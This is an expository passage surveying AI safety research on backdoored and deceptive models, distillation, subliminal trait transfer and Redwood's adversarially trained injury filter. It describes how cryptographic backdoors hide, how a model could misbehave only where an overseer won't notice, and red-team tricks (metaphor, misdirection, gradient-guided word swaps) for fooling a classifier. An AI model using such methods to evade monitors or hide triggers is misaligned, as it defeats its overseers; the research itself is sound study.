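*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in at least some kinds of network. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the program approves it.

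Their first construction is the best theoretical case for pseudo-inputs. It works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a digital-signature checker to the classifier, and a valid signature hidden in the application changes the decision. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the key can produce one. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even given the weights, so ordinary adversarial training cannot work here. But the checker itself is not disguised in the network, so an overseer that could read the network might describe the trigger as "an application with a valid signature" and penalise it.

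The second construction hides the mechanism as well. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The company draws those numbers from a distribution that looks normal but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. An overseer that reliably found the backdoor would therefore disprove that assumption, however many copies of the student it contained.

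Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a small network of a more common type, but neither result covers a language model whose weights have all been trained. Both need a trainer who tampers with the random numbers, which a developer distilling its own student can prevent. The hidden backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key. The signature version can survive any amount of further training, but it is not known whether the hidden backdoor can be made to survive it. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise small changes, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

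If nobody can find a trigger in advance, a defender might still recognise it on arrival. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$. Chance then picks a trigger, and the attacker builds a second function $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

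$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. Rarer triggers are easier to catch because a function that behaves normally on all but a tiny fraction of inputs is unusual.

The defence in the proof is a form of distillation. The defender trains several new students on random samples of the suspect function's outputs, has them vote on the input being checked, and flags that input if the result differs from the suspect function's output. If the backdoor affects one input in a billion, each student can train on about 200 million samples with at most a one-in-five chance of seeing an affected one. So distillation can remove a hidden failure as well as introduce one, at least when the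 students can learn the rest of the function from those samples.

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. For polynomial-size circuits, which include most practical computations, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and a strong method of scrambling programs both exist. Decision trees of moderate size are much easier to defend. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to flag inputs that reach an unusually deep part of the tree, which takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender is then examining how the function reached its answer, much as Hubinger's overseer would need to.

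The trigger in the game must be random, because attackers who could choose it would find it too easy to hide a backdoor. But a student's own trigger need not be random. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledges that the results are relevant to deceptive models only as far as the analogy holds. Deceptive models behave well in training to get a chance to misbehave later.

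The most encouraging result for distillation is a proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) that an attacker who can act only through the labels on training examples can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. Training that installs the rule from labelled examples is a way of learning it, so a defender with as many examples could run the same training and recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position became easier to recover as it became easier to install. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both installation and recovery stayed at chance.

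An ordinary teacher influences its student through outputs, which serve as labels, so a teacher's cryptographic backdoor should be hard to pass on this way. But recovering an easier rule requires labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them. The theorem also assumes that training and evaluation inputs come from the same distribution, which a developer worried about off-distribution failures can't assume.

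### Who oversees the overseer

$\text{Amp}(M)$ consists largely of copies of $M$, so a student with a harmful aim would be helping to inspect itself. This creates what Hubinger calls the recursion problem, which is how to keep the overseer acceptable when the student inside it isn't. Solving that would still leave the oversight problem, which is how an acceptable overseer could make an unacceptable student acceptable.

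His answer to the recursion problem is to build the overseer from an older student that developers already trust and to keep people in it, at least early on. Suppose a student would need at least 1,000 training steps to become able to deceive that overseer. After 999 steps, the overseer uses binary search to find the first unacceptable saved version, which takes about ten inspections, and training restarts from the version just before it. The search works only if bad behaviour persists once it appears, and somebody has to know that the safe interval is 1,000 steps rather than 100.

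Solving the oversight problem requires that the true chance of failure be low whenever the overseer reports that it is low. For every bad student, there must also be a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Finally, training must be able to find a good student that the overseer can confidently pass.

Hubinger expects the last of these to be the hardest. An overseer should be highly uncertain about a student it can't interpret, so it can reject a bad student without seeing it fail. To accept a good student, though, it needs strong evidence that the student is safe. Suppose the developers will accept one failure in a billion calls. If the overseer still sees a 1% chance that the student contains a hidden rule that makes it fail on one call in a million, its estimate of the failure rate can't fall below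 one in a hundred million. That is ten times the limit, so the student would be rejected even if it were perfectly safe.

That is why *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats transparency as the bottleneck. The overseer must know more about the student than the student knows about itself, including how it would behave on inputs nobody can produce. Developers could inspect the finished student, reward it during training for being easy to read, or give it a more readable architecture. Hubinger expects to need some combination of these, and thinks the approach is unlikely to work without an adequate method.

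One of his sketches splits the student into a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective, so the overseer mainly has to check the objective. Another trains only the model of the world and leaves the decisions to people. Commenters doubted both, because intelligence may not separate cleanly into these parts and a very accurate predictor might have to search for plans anyway. To forecast Apple's share price, for example, it might need to work out whether the company's engineers can solve a technical problem.

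### Other hard cases and objections

RSA-2048 is one of several hard cases. A student might fail at random at a very low rate, which is the case behind Hubinger's calculation from clean trials. It might be harmless now but become deceptive when given more time to think, so the overseer would have to judge what the student could become. A student that keeps learning after deployment could itself be safe but still learn an unsafe strategy. A student might also learn its own copy of the catastrophe check and use it to misbehave only where the overseer wouldn't notice.

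Commenters raised a more general worry that penalising whatever the overseer detects could produce a student whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the check only has to work until the student becomes deceptive. He argued that the danger before then is ordinary overfitting, and that the check could enforce a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the overseer acting early enough.

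Another commenter pointed out that the adversary has to think of the dangerous situation in advance, while the student only has to react when it arrives. If the student planned its misbehaviour, the adversary may be able to find the plan in its weights, but there may be no plan to find if the student would go wrong without ever having considered the situation.

The probabilities can also depend on each other in a loop. Proposing a failure leads to training that removes it. The failure then becomes less likely in deployment and so less worth proposing, which weakens the pressure to remove it. The commenter who raised this problem suggested asking what would happen if training stopped and deployment began now, and reported that Hubinger had come to prefer inspecting a property such as myopia directly, without pseudo-inputs.

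Nobody appears to have built the full procedure, in which an amplified model describes a failure, estimates both probabilities and trains the student on their product. Researchers have built a cruder relaxation in which the adversary changes the student's internal activations. Against the RSA-2048 student, such an adversary could try to activate the student's internal signal that the primes have appeared, without knowing the primes.

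## What students inherit in distillation experiments

A student model can acquire a failure that an adversary could later find, even without a backdoor or a hidden aim. For example, a student trained on a payroll team's finished work sees only the situations that the team got into. If the student deletes the wrong log file, it creates a situation the team never did, and its training doesn't cover what to do next. This makes a second mistake more likely, and each mistake takes the student further from anything it has seen.

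### How a student's errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on this damage. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and the student differs from its teacher with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured in situations that the teacher gets into. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when system $\pi$ does the whole task, with each step costing between 0 and 1. For the student $\pi_S$ and the teacher $\pi_T$,

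$$J(\pi_S)\le J(\pi_T)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Roughly, one factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the first mistake could happen, and the other counts the steps it could spoil. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound allows 10 extra bad steps per task. If the first mistake ruins every step after it, the average is about 5 extra bad steps. The student would still do very well in a test that used only the team's situations, getting through 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time.

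The picture improves if $\varepsilon$ measures the student's errors in the situations that it gets into itself. The bound becomes

$$J(\pi_S)\le J(\pi_T)+uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the payroll team can repair any mistake within a step or two, $u$ is about 1 or 2, and the same error rate costs only 0.1 to 0.2 bad steps per task. But if the student switches off the security monitoring and an intruder gets in before anyone can switch it back on, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. So the advantage disappears for irreversible failures, which are the ones that worst-case reliability is about.

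Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to make errors rare in the situations the student itself reaches. The student attempts the task, the expert provides the action it would have taken at each point the student reached, and the student retrains on all the corrections collected so far. After several rounds, the student has practised recovering from its own mistakes. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

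The quadratic penalty is avoidable in more cases than researchers long assumed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how many demonstrations a student needs, instead of taking its error rate as given. They assumed the student trains with the logarithmic loss, standard for language models, and uses the same weights at every step. Under these assumptions, if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length, even when the student learns only from the expert's own work. Language models choose partly at random, and for such experts quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though a condition similar to a small $u$ restores the linear rate.

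The main analysis also assumes that the student could in principle match the expert exactly, but one fast model copying forty agents and an engineer may be unable to do so. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic rate as a worst case for students that learn step-by-step reasoning from a teacher's text.

### Training on the student's own answers

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, brought DAgger's idea to language models. Their method mixes a fixed collection of answers with answers that the student writes during training:

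$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\big[\mathcal{D}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathcal{D}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the student's next-word probabilities differ from the teacher's along answer $y$, and $\lambda$ is the share of answers that the student writes itself. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary off-policy distillation, and $\lambda=1$ gives the fully on-policy version. Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. They found that the on-policy version improved the students 2.1 times as much as older methods on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

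Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* also prefers this method because of compounding errors. But the prompts $x$ still come from the developers' list, so on-policy training corrects only the drift caused by the student's own words. A customer's unfamiliar live system is as far outside the training data as before. The payroll team would also be hard to use as the teacher because it can't supply next-word probabilities. It would have to review the student's drafts instead, which might take hundreds of calls per draft.

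On-policy distillation helps safety as well as ability in at least one case. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes using SafeLM, a model with safety built into its initial training, as the teacher for SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation made SmolLM2 harder to attack, while off-policy distillation could leave it more vulnerable than ordinary safety training would have.

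On-policy training also requires the teacher to guide answers it would never have started, and even a careful teacher may do this badly. In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the student with added guidelines on refusing harmful requests. When the student begins a harmful answer, the teacher has to guide the rest of it, and its guidance breaks down towards the end.

### Refusals after distillation

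Students can lose their existing safety training even when the new training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using Dolly, a standard collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. One version of the training used the chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's), and another used the same content as plain text. All the tests used the chat template, as customers normally would.

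The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, on whichever test showed the largest rise for that family.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

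Students that trained with the chat template also improved more at following instructions, so the safer format meant a smaller improvement. In the last column, the students learned from Dolly's written answers without any teacher. Gemma and Qwen lost as much safety that way as they did in distillation, which suggests that further training on harmless text caused most of their loss. Only the Llama student lost much more safety with a teacher than without one.

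Budathoki and colleagues' cross-check only weakly supports their conclusion that the student's template matters more than the teacher's. They gave teacher and student different templates in the Llama and Gemma families. On HarmBench, the Llama student complied with 13.4% of harmful requests when only the student had the chat template and 11.4% when only the teacher had it, both close to the original 12.2%. The large safety losses appeared when the two templates matched, even when both were plain text. One possible explanation is that a teacher whose template differs from the student's has less influence on the student overall, whether good or bad.

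Direct training on refusals can also make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all meant to elicit harmful answers. They trained three students on those answers and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. Only four of the ten test languages had appeared in training.

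The teacher gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 5.0% before distillation to 21.6% after it. The Gemma student averaged 19.7% over repeated runs, so the increase was not peculiar to one training run. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, though the Llama difference could be chance.

Many of o1-mini's answers were more than plain refusals, and another model classified a third of them as borderline, such as a careful discussion of controversial history. A teacher with good judgement can give such an answer safely, but a small student may learn to engage with the request without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed the borderline answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed, although the students still did worse at mathematical reasoning. A payroll team's best answers may well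 be borderline too, since the team is valuable for judging cases that a simple rule would get wrong.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its output. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, recounted in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), they told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model, which had not been told this, on those numbers alone, and the copy came to prefer owls. Students have picked up misaligned behaviour from numbers, code and written reasoning in the same way.

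The effect mostly requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that shows why this matters, and the case of squared error is short enough to give here. Let $\delta$ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let $\mathbf{J}$ be the matrix that says how each output on the training inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\mathbf{J}\delta$, and one small training step of size $\alpha$ moves the student's weights by $\alpha\,\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

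$$\langle \alpha\,\mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{J}\delta,\;\delta\rangle=\alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{J}\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

which cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher got its love of owls from a small training step, the student's step on lists of numbers pushes it slightly the same way, or at worst leaves it where it was. Nothing of the kind holds for a student with different starting weights, because the same weight does a different job in each network.

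The theorem covers a single tiny training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

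The student's updates pointed towards learning digits in 78% of training steps, but only very slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. A milder method, which keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, left accuracy at 49%. The method that worked requires knowing the trait in advance, because the trainers have to calculate which direction to remove.

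In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in language models to a single steering vector, a fixed set of values that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They computed the vector by averaging the difference that an instruction such as "You love cats" made to the teacher's activations. Removing it while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the transfer. A teacher given the vector instead of the instruction still passed on the trait. Training gave the student a very similar vector, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the new behaviour.

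This account also explains why students sometimes don't acquire the teacher's preference. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model's preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either. Vectors from one model family made the number lists of another family harder to predict, so learning them would not have helped a student predict lists from a teacher in a different family.

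The effect is narrower than the first experiments suggested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, an efficient form of training that freezes the model and learns a small addition to its weights. The effect peaked at intermediate sizes of this addition and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning in language models only with LoRA. Training all the weights does seem to prevent these animal preferences, but it can't be a general cure, since Kitkana and Arora trained all of their student's weights.

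Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually appeared only under the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. They call the effect fragile, and it is a fragile way to transmit behaviour, but this makes safety testing harder. The student effectively has a trigger, so a test with the wrong system prompt would miss most of the behaviour.

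On-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it wrote itself, doesn't prevent the transfer of misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers give harmful answers by training them on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice. Students that started from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. With on-policy distillation, misalignment transferred about as strongly as in off-policy distillation on the teacher's full probabilities, and more strongly than in training on the teacher's text.

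With the same teacher, changing the prompts changed how much misalignment the student picked up. The teacher determined where the misalignment showed most, usually on the kind of task that had corrupted the teacher, whatever the subject. An aligned teacher reversed the damage just as broadly. These experiments used LoRA, so it is unclear how much would survive full training. But they show that inspecting the data is not enough, and that a payroll company would have to establish that its team was sound.

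Egan and colleagues look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. They have the suspect teacher generate several very different datasets, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and record how the weights change. The changes due to skills should vary between datasets, while those due to a hidden trait should stay much the same. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in weights and $S$ is the matrix describing how the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, which downweights directions in which the changes vary more. When the hidden trait was a preference for an animal, amplifying the estimated direction made models mention the animal in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on other tasks.

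The procedure always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait is present to a similar degree in every dataset, which might not be true of a backdoor that is inactive until triggered.

### Which backdoors survive

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors that made a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests. The backdoored teachers complied with 10% to 93% of requests that carried the trigger. They then distilled each teacher into a clean student using ordinary instructions, and every student complied with fewer than 6% of the triggered requests. The triggers were rare words that hardly ever appeared in the students' training data, so the students had almost nothing to learn the behaviour from.

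That is reassuring only if the attacker did not plan for distillation. De Muri and colleagues designed new triggers for attackers who can guess what kind of data a developer will use. Parts of these triggers appear in ordinary text and slightly shift the teacher's probabilities towards the harmful behaviour, even though its written answers look normal. Students learned the association and responded to the full trigger up to about 60% of the time. The attack often worked even when the attacker guessed the wrong dataset.

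If the signal lies in the probabilities, training on text alone should block most of it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports this result. In its experiments, a trigger like De Muri and colleagues' made teachers refuse ordinary requests at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same prompts refused between 19% and 85.5%, though none had trained on an example of the backdoor in action.

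Kaneko's theorem on poisoned labels supports the same conclusion, since a written answer gives the student much less information than a full list of probabilities. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because training on the probabilities makes distillation efficient but also passes on more of whatever is hidden in the teacher.

Students trained only on a teacher's text can still inherit some of what it learned. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a hard science test, and then trained students on number lists the teachers wrote. The students' GPQA scores rose by 3.2 percentage points on average. A check on one student weakens this evidence. Number lists from a teacher that had never seen the questions raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the teacher that had, a difference of three answers on the 198-question test. The gap grew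 to 5 points when the teachers wrote ordinary responses instead of numbers.

A student that inherits a backdoor may not inherit the teacher's exact trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, made teachers refuse whenever a rare two-letter string appeared, and put the string in 5% of the 3,000 distillation prompts. They tested teachers and students on the real trigger and on six other two-letter strings. A backdoor is selective if the real trigger causes many more refusals than the others.

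When the trigger string had appeared at random places in the training prompts, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, for different reasons. Qwen students refused on only 16% of real triggers and 19% of false ones, so the backdoor had barely transferred. Gemma students refused on 79% of real triggers, but they also refused on 26% of false ones, compared with 14% for their teachers, so they had learned a broader backdoor than their teachers had.

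When the trigger string always came at the end of a request, students were often more precise than their teachers. Qwen teachers refused on almost any two letters at the end, whether or not they were the real trigger. Their students still refused on 95% of real triggers but on only 44% of false ones. Llama students were also much more precise than their teachers.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using 150 examples that paired the trigger with a refusal. For triggers at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well from those examples alone, while the much smaller Qwen student needed its teacher to learn it. Poisoned training data can therefore cause most of the backdoor learning that developers might attribute to the teacher.

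Gemma teachers that had learned a backdoor trigger at the end of a request also responded to it elsewhere in the request, but their students responded only when it was at the end. An auditor who tested the trigger in the middle of a request would see it work on the teacher and fail on the student, and might conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor. Auditors therefore need to search the student for triggers separately, using their search of the teacher as a starting point.

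### Leaving an unwanted capability behind

Distillation can also remove things that developers don't want in a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied methods for making a model forget a skill. The usual methods only hide the skill, and a little further training brings it back. To test the best case for hiding, Lee and colleagues first trained a model that knew English and Korean to match the outputs of one that had learned only English. The match was almost perfect, but when they trained both models on Korean text, the first relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it. Two models with nearly the same behaviour can therefore have quite different underlying abilities.

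A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never known it. The result held in most tests when the teacher's Korean was merely hidden, and again in experiments where the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. The student picked up the teacher's behavior but not the abilities the teacher no longer showed. Shared starting weights also mattered in subliminal learning, so starting the student from random weights looks like a useful precaution against both problems.

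They are also expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+a\,b\,N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $b$ sets its strength and $a$ sets how much of the old model to lose. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. At its strongest setting this was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

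The main experiments used a model of only 100 million parameters, though the method also helped on a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The method's larger limitation for worst-case safety is that somebody has to identify the unwanted skill and suppress it in the teacher first. It can't remove the payroll student's habit of clearing obstacles, because the team never showed the behavior that needs suppressing. Another option for backdoors is to attack the model's activations during training.

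### A constraint on the worst step

All these methods train the student to match its teacher on average, so close agreement in one place can offset a serious departure in another. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, replace the average with a hard limit. In their example, a student trained without this limit learned to reach correct answers by bad reasoning. It miscalculated a percentage as 4.7619, then rounded it to 5 because that was the expected answer.

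Their method rewards the student for correct final answers, on condition that its working never strays too far from what the teacher might have written. If $y_t$ is the student's $t$-th word, the condition is

$$\max_{n\ge1}\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\le\;d$$

The sum is large when the teacher assigns low probability to the student's words, and the average must stay below $d$ at every point in the answer, not only at the end. If it rises above $d$, the whole attempt receives a large penalty that safe text afterwards cannot offset. Zimmer and colleagues proved that, as the penalty grows without limit, the best student breaks the condition with probability zero, if some student can meet it. The teacher is needed only during training. In tests on mathematics and programming, students answered about as many questions correctly as students trained only for correct answers,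 and their reasoning was sound more often.

The constraint is on reasoning quality, not safety. It measures how likely the student's words are under the teacher, and a polite, fluent answer that does something disastrous may score well. It also becomes looser for individual words as an answer gets longer. For example, if $d=0.5$, the total surprisal (the negative natural log of the teacher's probability for each word, summed) can reach 100 by word 200. If the first 199 words average 0.3, they total 59.7, which leaves up to 40.3 for the next word. A word that the teacher would choose once in a trillion times has a surprisal of only 27.6, so the student could take one step that its teacher would practically never take and still meet the condition.

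A safety version could apply the penalty whenever the catastrophe check returned 1, so good work elsewhere could not offset a catastrophe. But it would still miss unfamiliar inputs and any failure too rare to appear in training.

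## Redwood's injury filter: adversarial training with human attackers

In 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, set out to test how reliable adversarial training could make a language model. Redwood used a task that Christiano had proposed, in which the model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth that may contain anything except a new injury to a character.

Redwood used injuries in stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes because no formula can define an injury, yet a contractor can recognise one without special training. Redwood aimed to build a system that never wrote an injury, as far as anybody could tell. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that came fairly close to this on ordinary stories, but people could still fool it when they tried.

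### The generator and the filter

The sentences came from GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Redwood trained further on fan fiction. About 2.4% of its sentences introduced an injury. Redwood kept this generator unchanged and trained a separate classifier with 304 million parameters. Given the story so far and a proposed sentence, the classifier estimated the probability that the sentence added an injury. The system then used rejection sampling, discarding any sentence that scored above a set threshold and drawing another from the generator, up to 100 times.

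Redwood trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled by hand, each consisting of a three-sentence prompt and a one-sentence completion. Injuries are uncommon in random snippets, so Redwood searched for snippets likely to contain them, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from any food. This raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. A completion counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. Illness and death also counted. Contractors could also answer "Unsure", which Redwood treated as a yes in training.

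The contractors were the catastrophe check, but consulting them about every sentence in real use would have been too slow and expensive, so the classifier was a student that learned to copy their verdicts. Letting an injury through is the catastrophe, while discarding a harmless sentence matters only if the replacement is worse. Redwood therefore set the threshold for discarding a sentence as low as the quality of the stories allowed. Raters compared filtered with unfiltered sentences, where a score of 50% would mean that filtering did not reduce quality, and Redwood chose the lowest threshold that kept the 95% confidence interval for this score above 48%.

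That threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier rated as having more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious. This removed roughly a quarter of all harmless sentences. Raters hardly noticed the difference, preferring the filtered sentence between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time.

The filter can be this strict without much loss of quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the podcast host Filan suggested to Ziegler, the project's leader, that winning a game of Go leaves much less freedom. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a filter for such a task couldn't be as conservative without a significant loss of quality. Repairing payroll software is probably closer to Go, since only a few commands may fix the fault.

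### Three ways to fool the filter

The first classifier was easy to fool deliberately, so Redwood hired contractors to try. They typed a prompt and a completion into a web page, watched the classifier's score, and could submit the snippet if they thought it described an injury and it scored below 5%. Other contractors then checked the submissions. This manual attack added 1,492 snippets to the training data, 46% of which were confirmed to describe injuries.

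Labelling a snippet is much quicker than writing one. Redwood therefore had GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, reword the manual snippets in several ways, kept the versions that the classifier accepted, and sent those to contractors for labelling. This added 12,514 snippets, though only 21% of them were injurious.

For the last attack, contractors started from an ordinary injurious snippet and edited it with two tools. The first highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier's score, measured by how sharply the score responded to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. When a contractor clicked on a word, the second tool listed replacements that a third language model had suggested to fit the gap, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to pick replacements that kept the injury. This attack produced 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious.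 Partway through, Redwood retrained the classifier on the data it had collected so far, and the average time per successful snippet rose from 13 minutes to 22.

Many of the attackers came from the data-labelling company Surge AI, which found that very patient people with a creative writing background did best. Euphemisms and double negatives failed. Metaphors, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood, and misdirection worked better. In one example, a crate will crush Jackie's legs unless she presses a button before a timer runs out, and then the timer runs out.

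Redwood also tried automatic attacks. A program that swaps words to lower the classifier's score may also remove the injury, so somebody has to check that the injury is still there. If another model could check this reliably, Redwood should have used that model as the classifier.

Redwood let the attackers write completions that the generator would hardly ever produce. This made their job easier, and it also helped Redwood look for every weakness in the classifier, including those that GPT-Neo's completions would never expose. Those weaknesses mattered because a future model with a harmful aim might deliberately choose strange text to get past a filter.

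### Counting what still gets through

Redwood tested the filter on a large random sample and against new attacks. Ziegler told Filan that these tests correspond loosely to two strategies a model hiding a harmful aim could use. It could misbehave at random but very rarely, or it could wait for a clear sign that training is over.

For the random test, at least two contractors labelled each of 100,033 new snippets, and they found 2,447 injuries. The first classifier missed two of them. The failure rate after filtering is the share of the whole system's outputs that still contain an injury, which is not the same as two divided by the number of snippets the classifier accepted.

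Suppose half of all prompts are quiet scenes, where the classifier accepts 99% of sentences and never misses an injury. The other half are battles, where it accepts only 5% of sentences, and a fifth of those contain an injury it missed. In a test with 1,000 sentences of each kind, it accepts 990 quiet sentences and 50 battle sentences. Only 10 of these 1,040 sentences are injurious, just under 1%. But in use, the system keeps drawing sentences for each prompt until the classifier accepts one. A fifth of the battles then end in an injury, so the failure rate across all prompts is 10%.

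Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to prompts whose completions the classifier seldom accepts. They generated 100 completions for each prompt to estimate the chance of acceptance, $\hat p(x)$. If $A$ is the set of test snippets that the classifier accepts, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 when the contractors found an injury and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{\hat p(x)}$$

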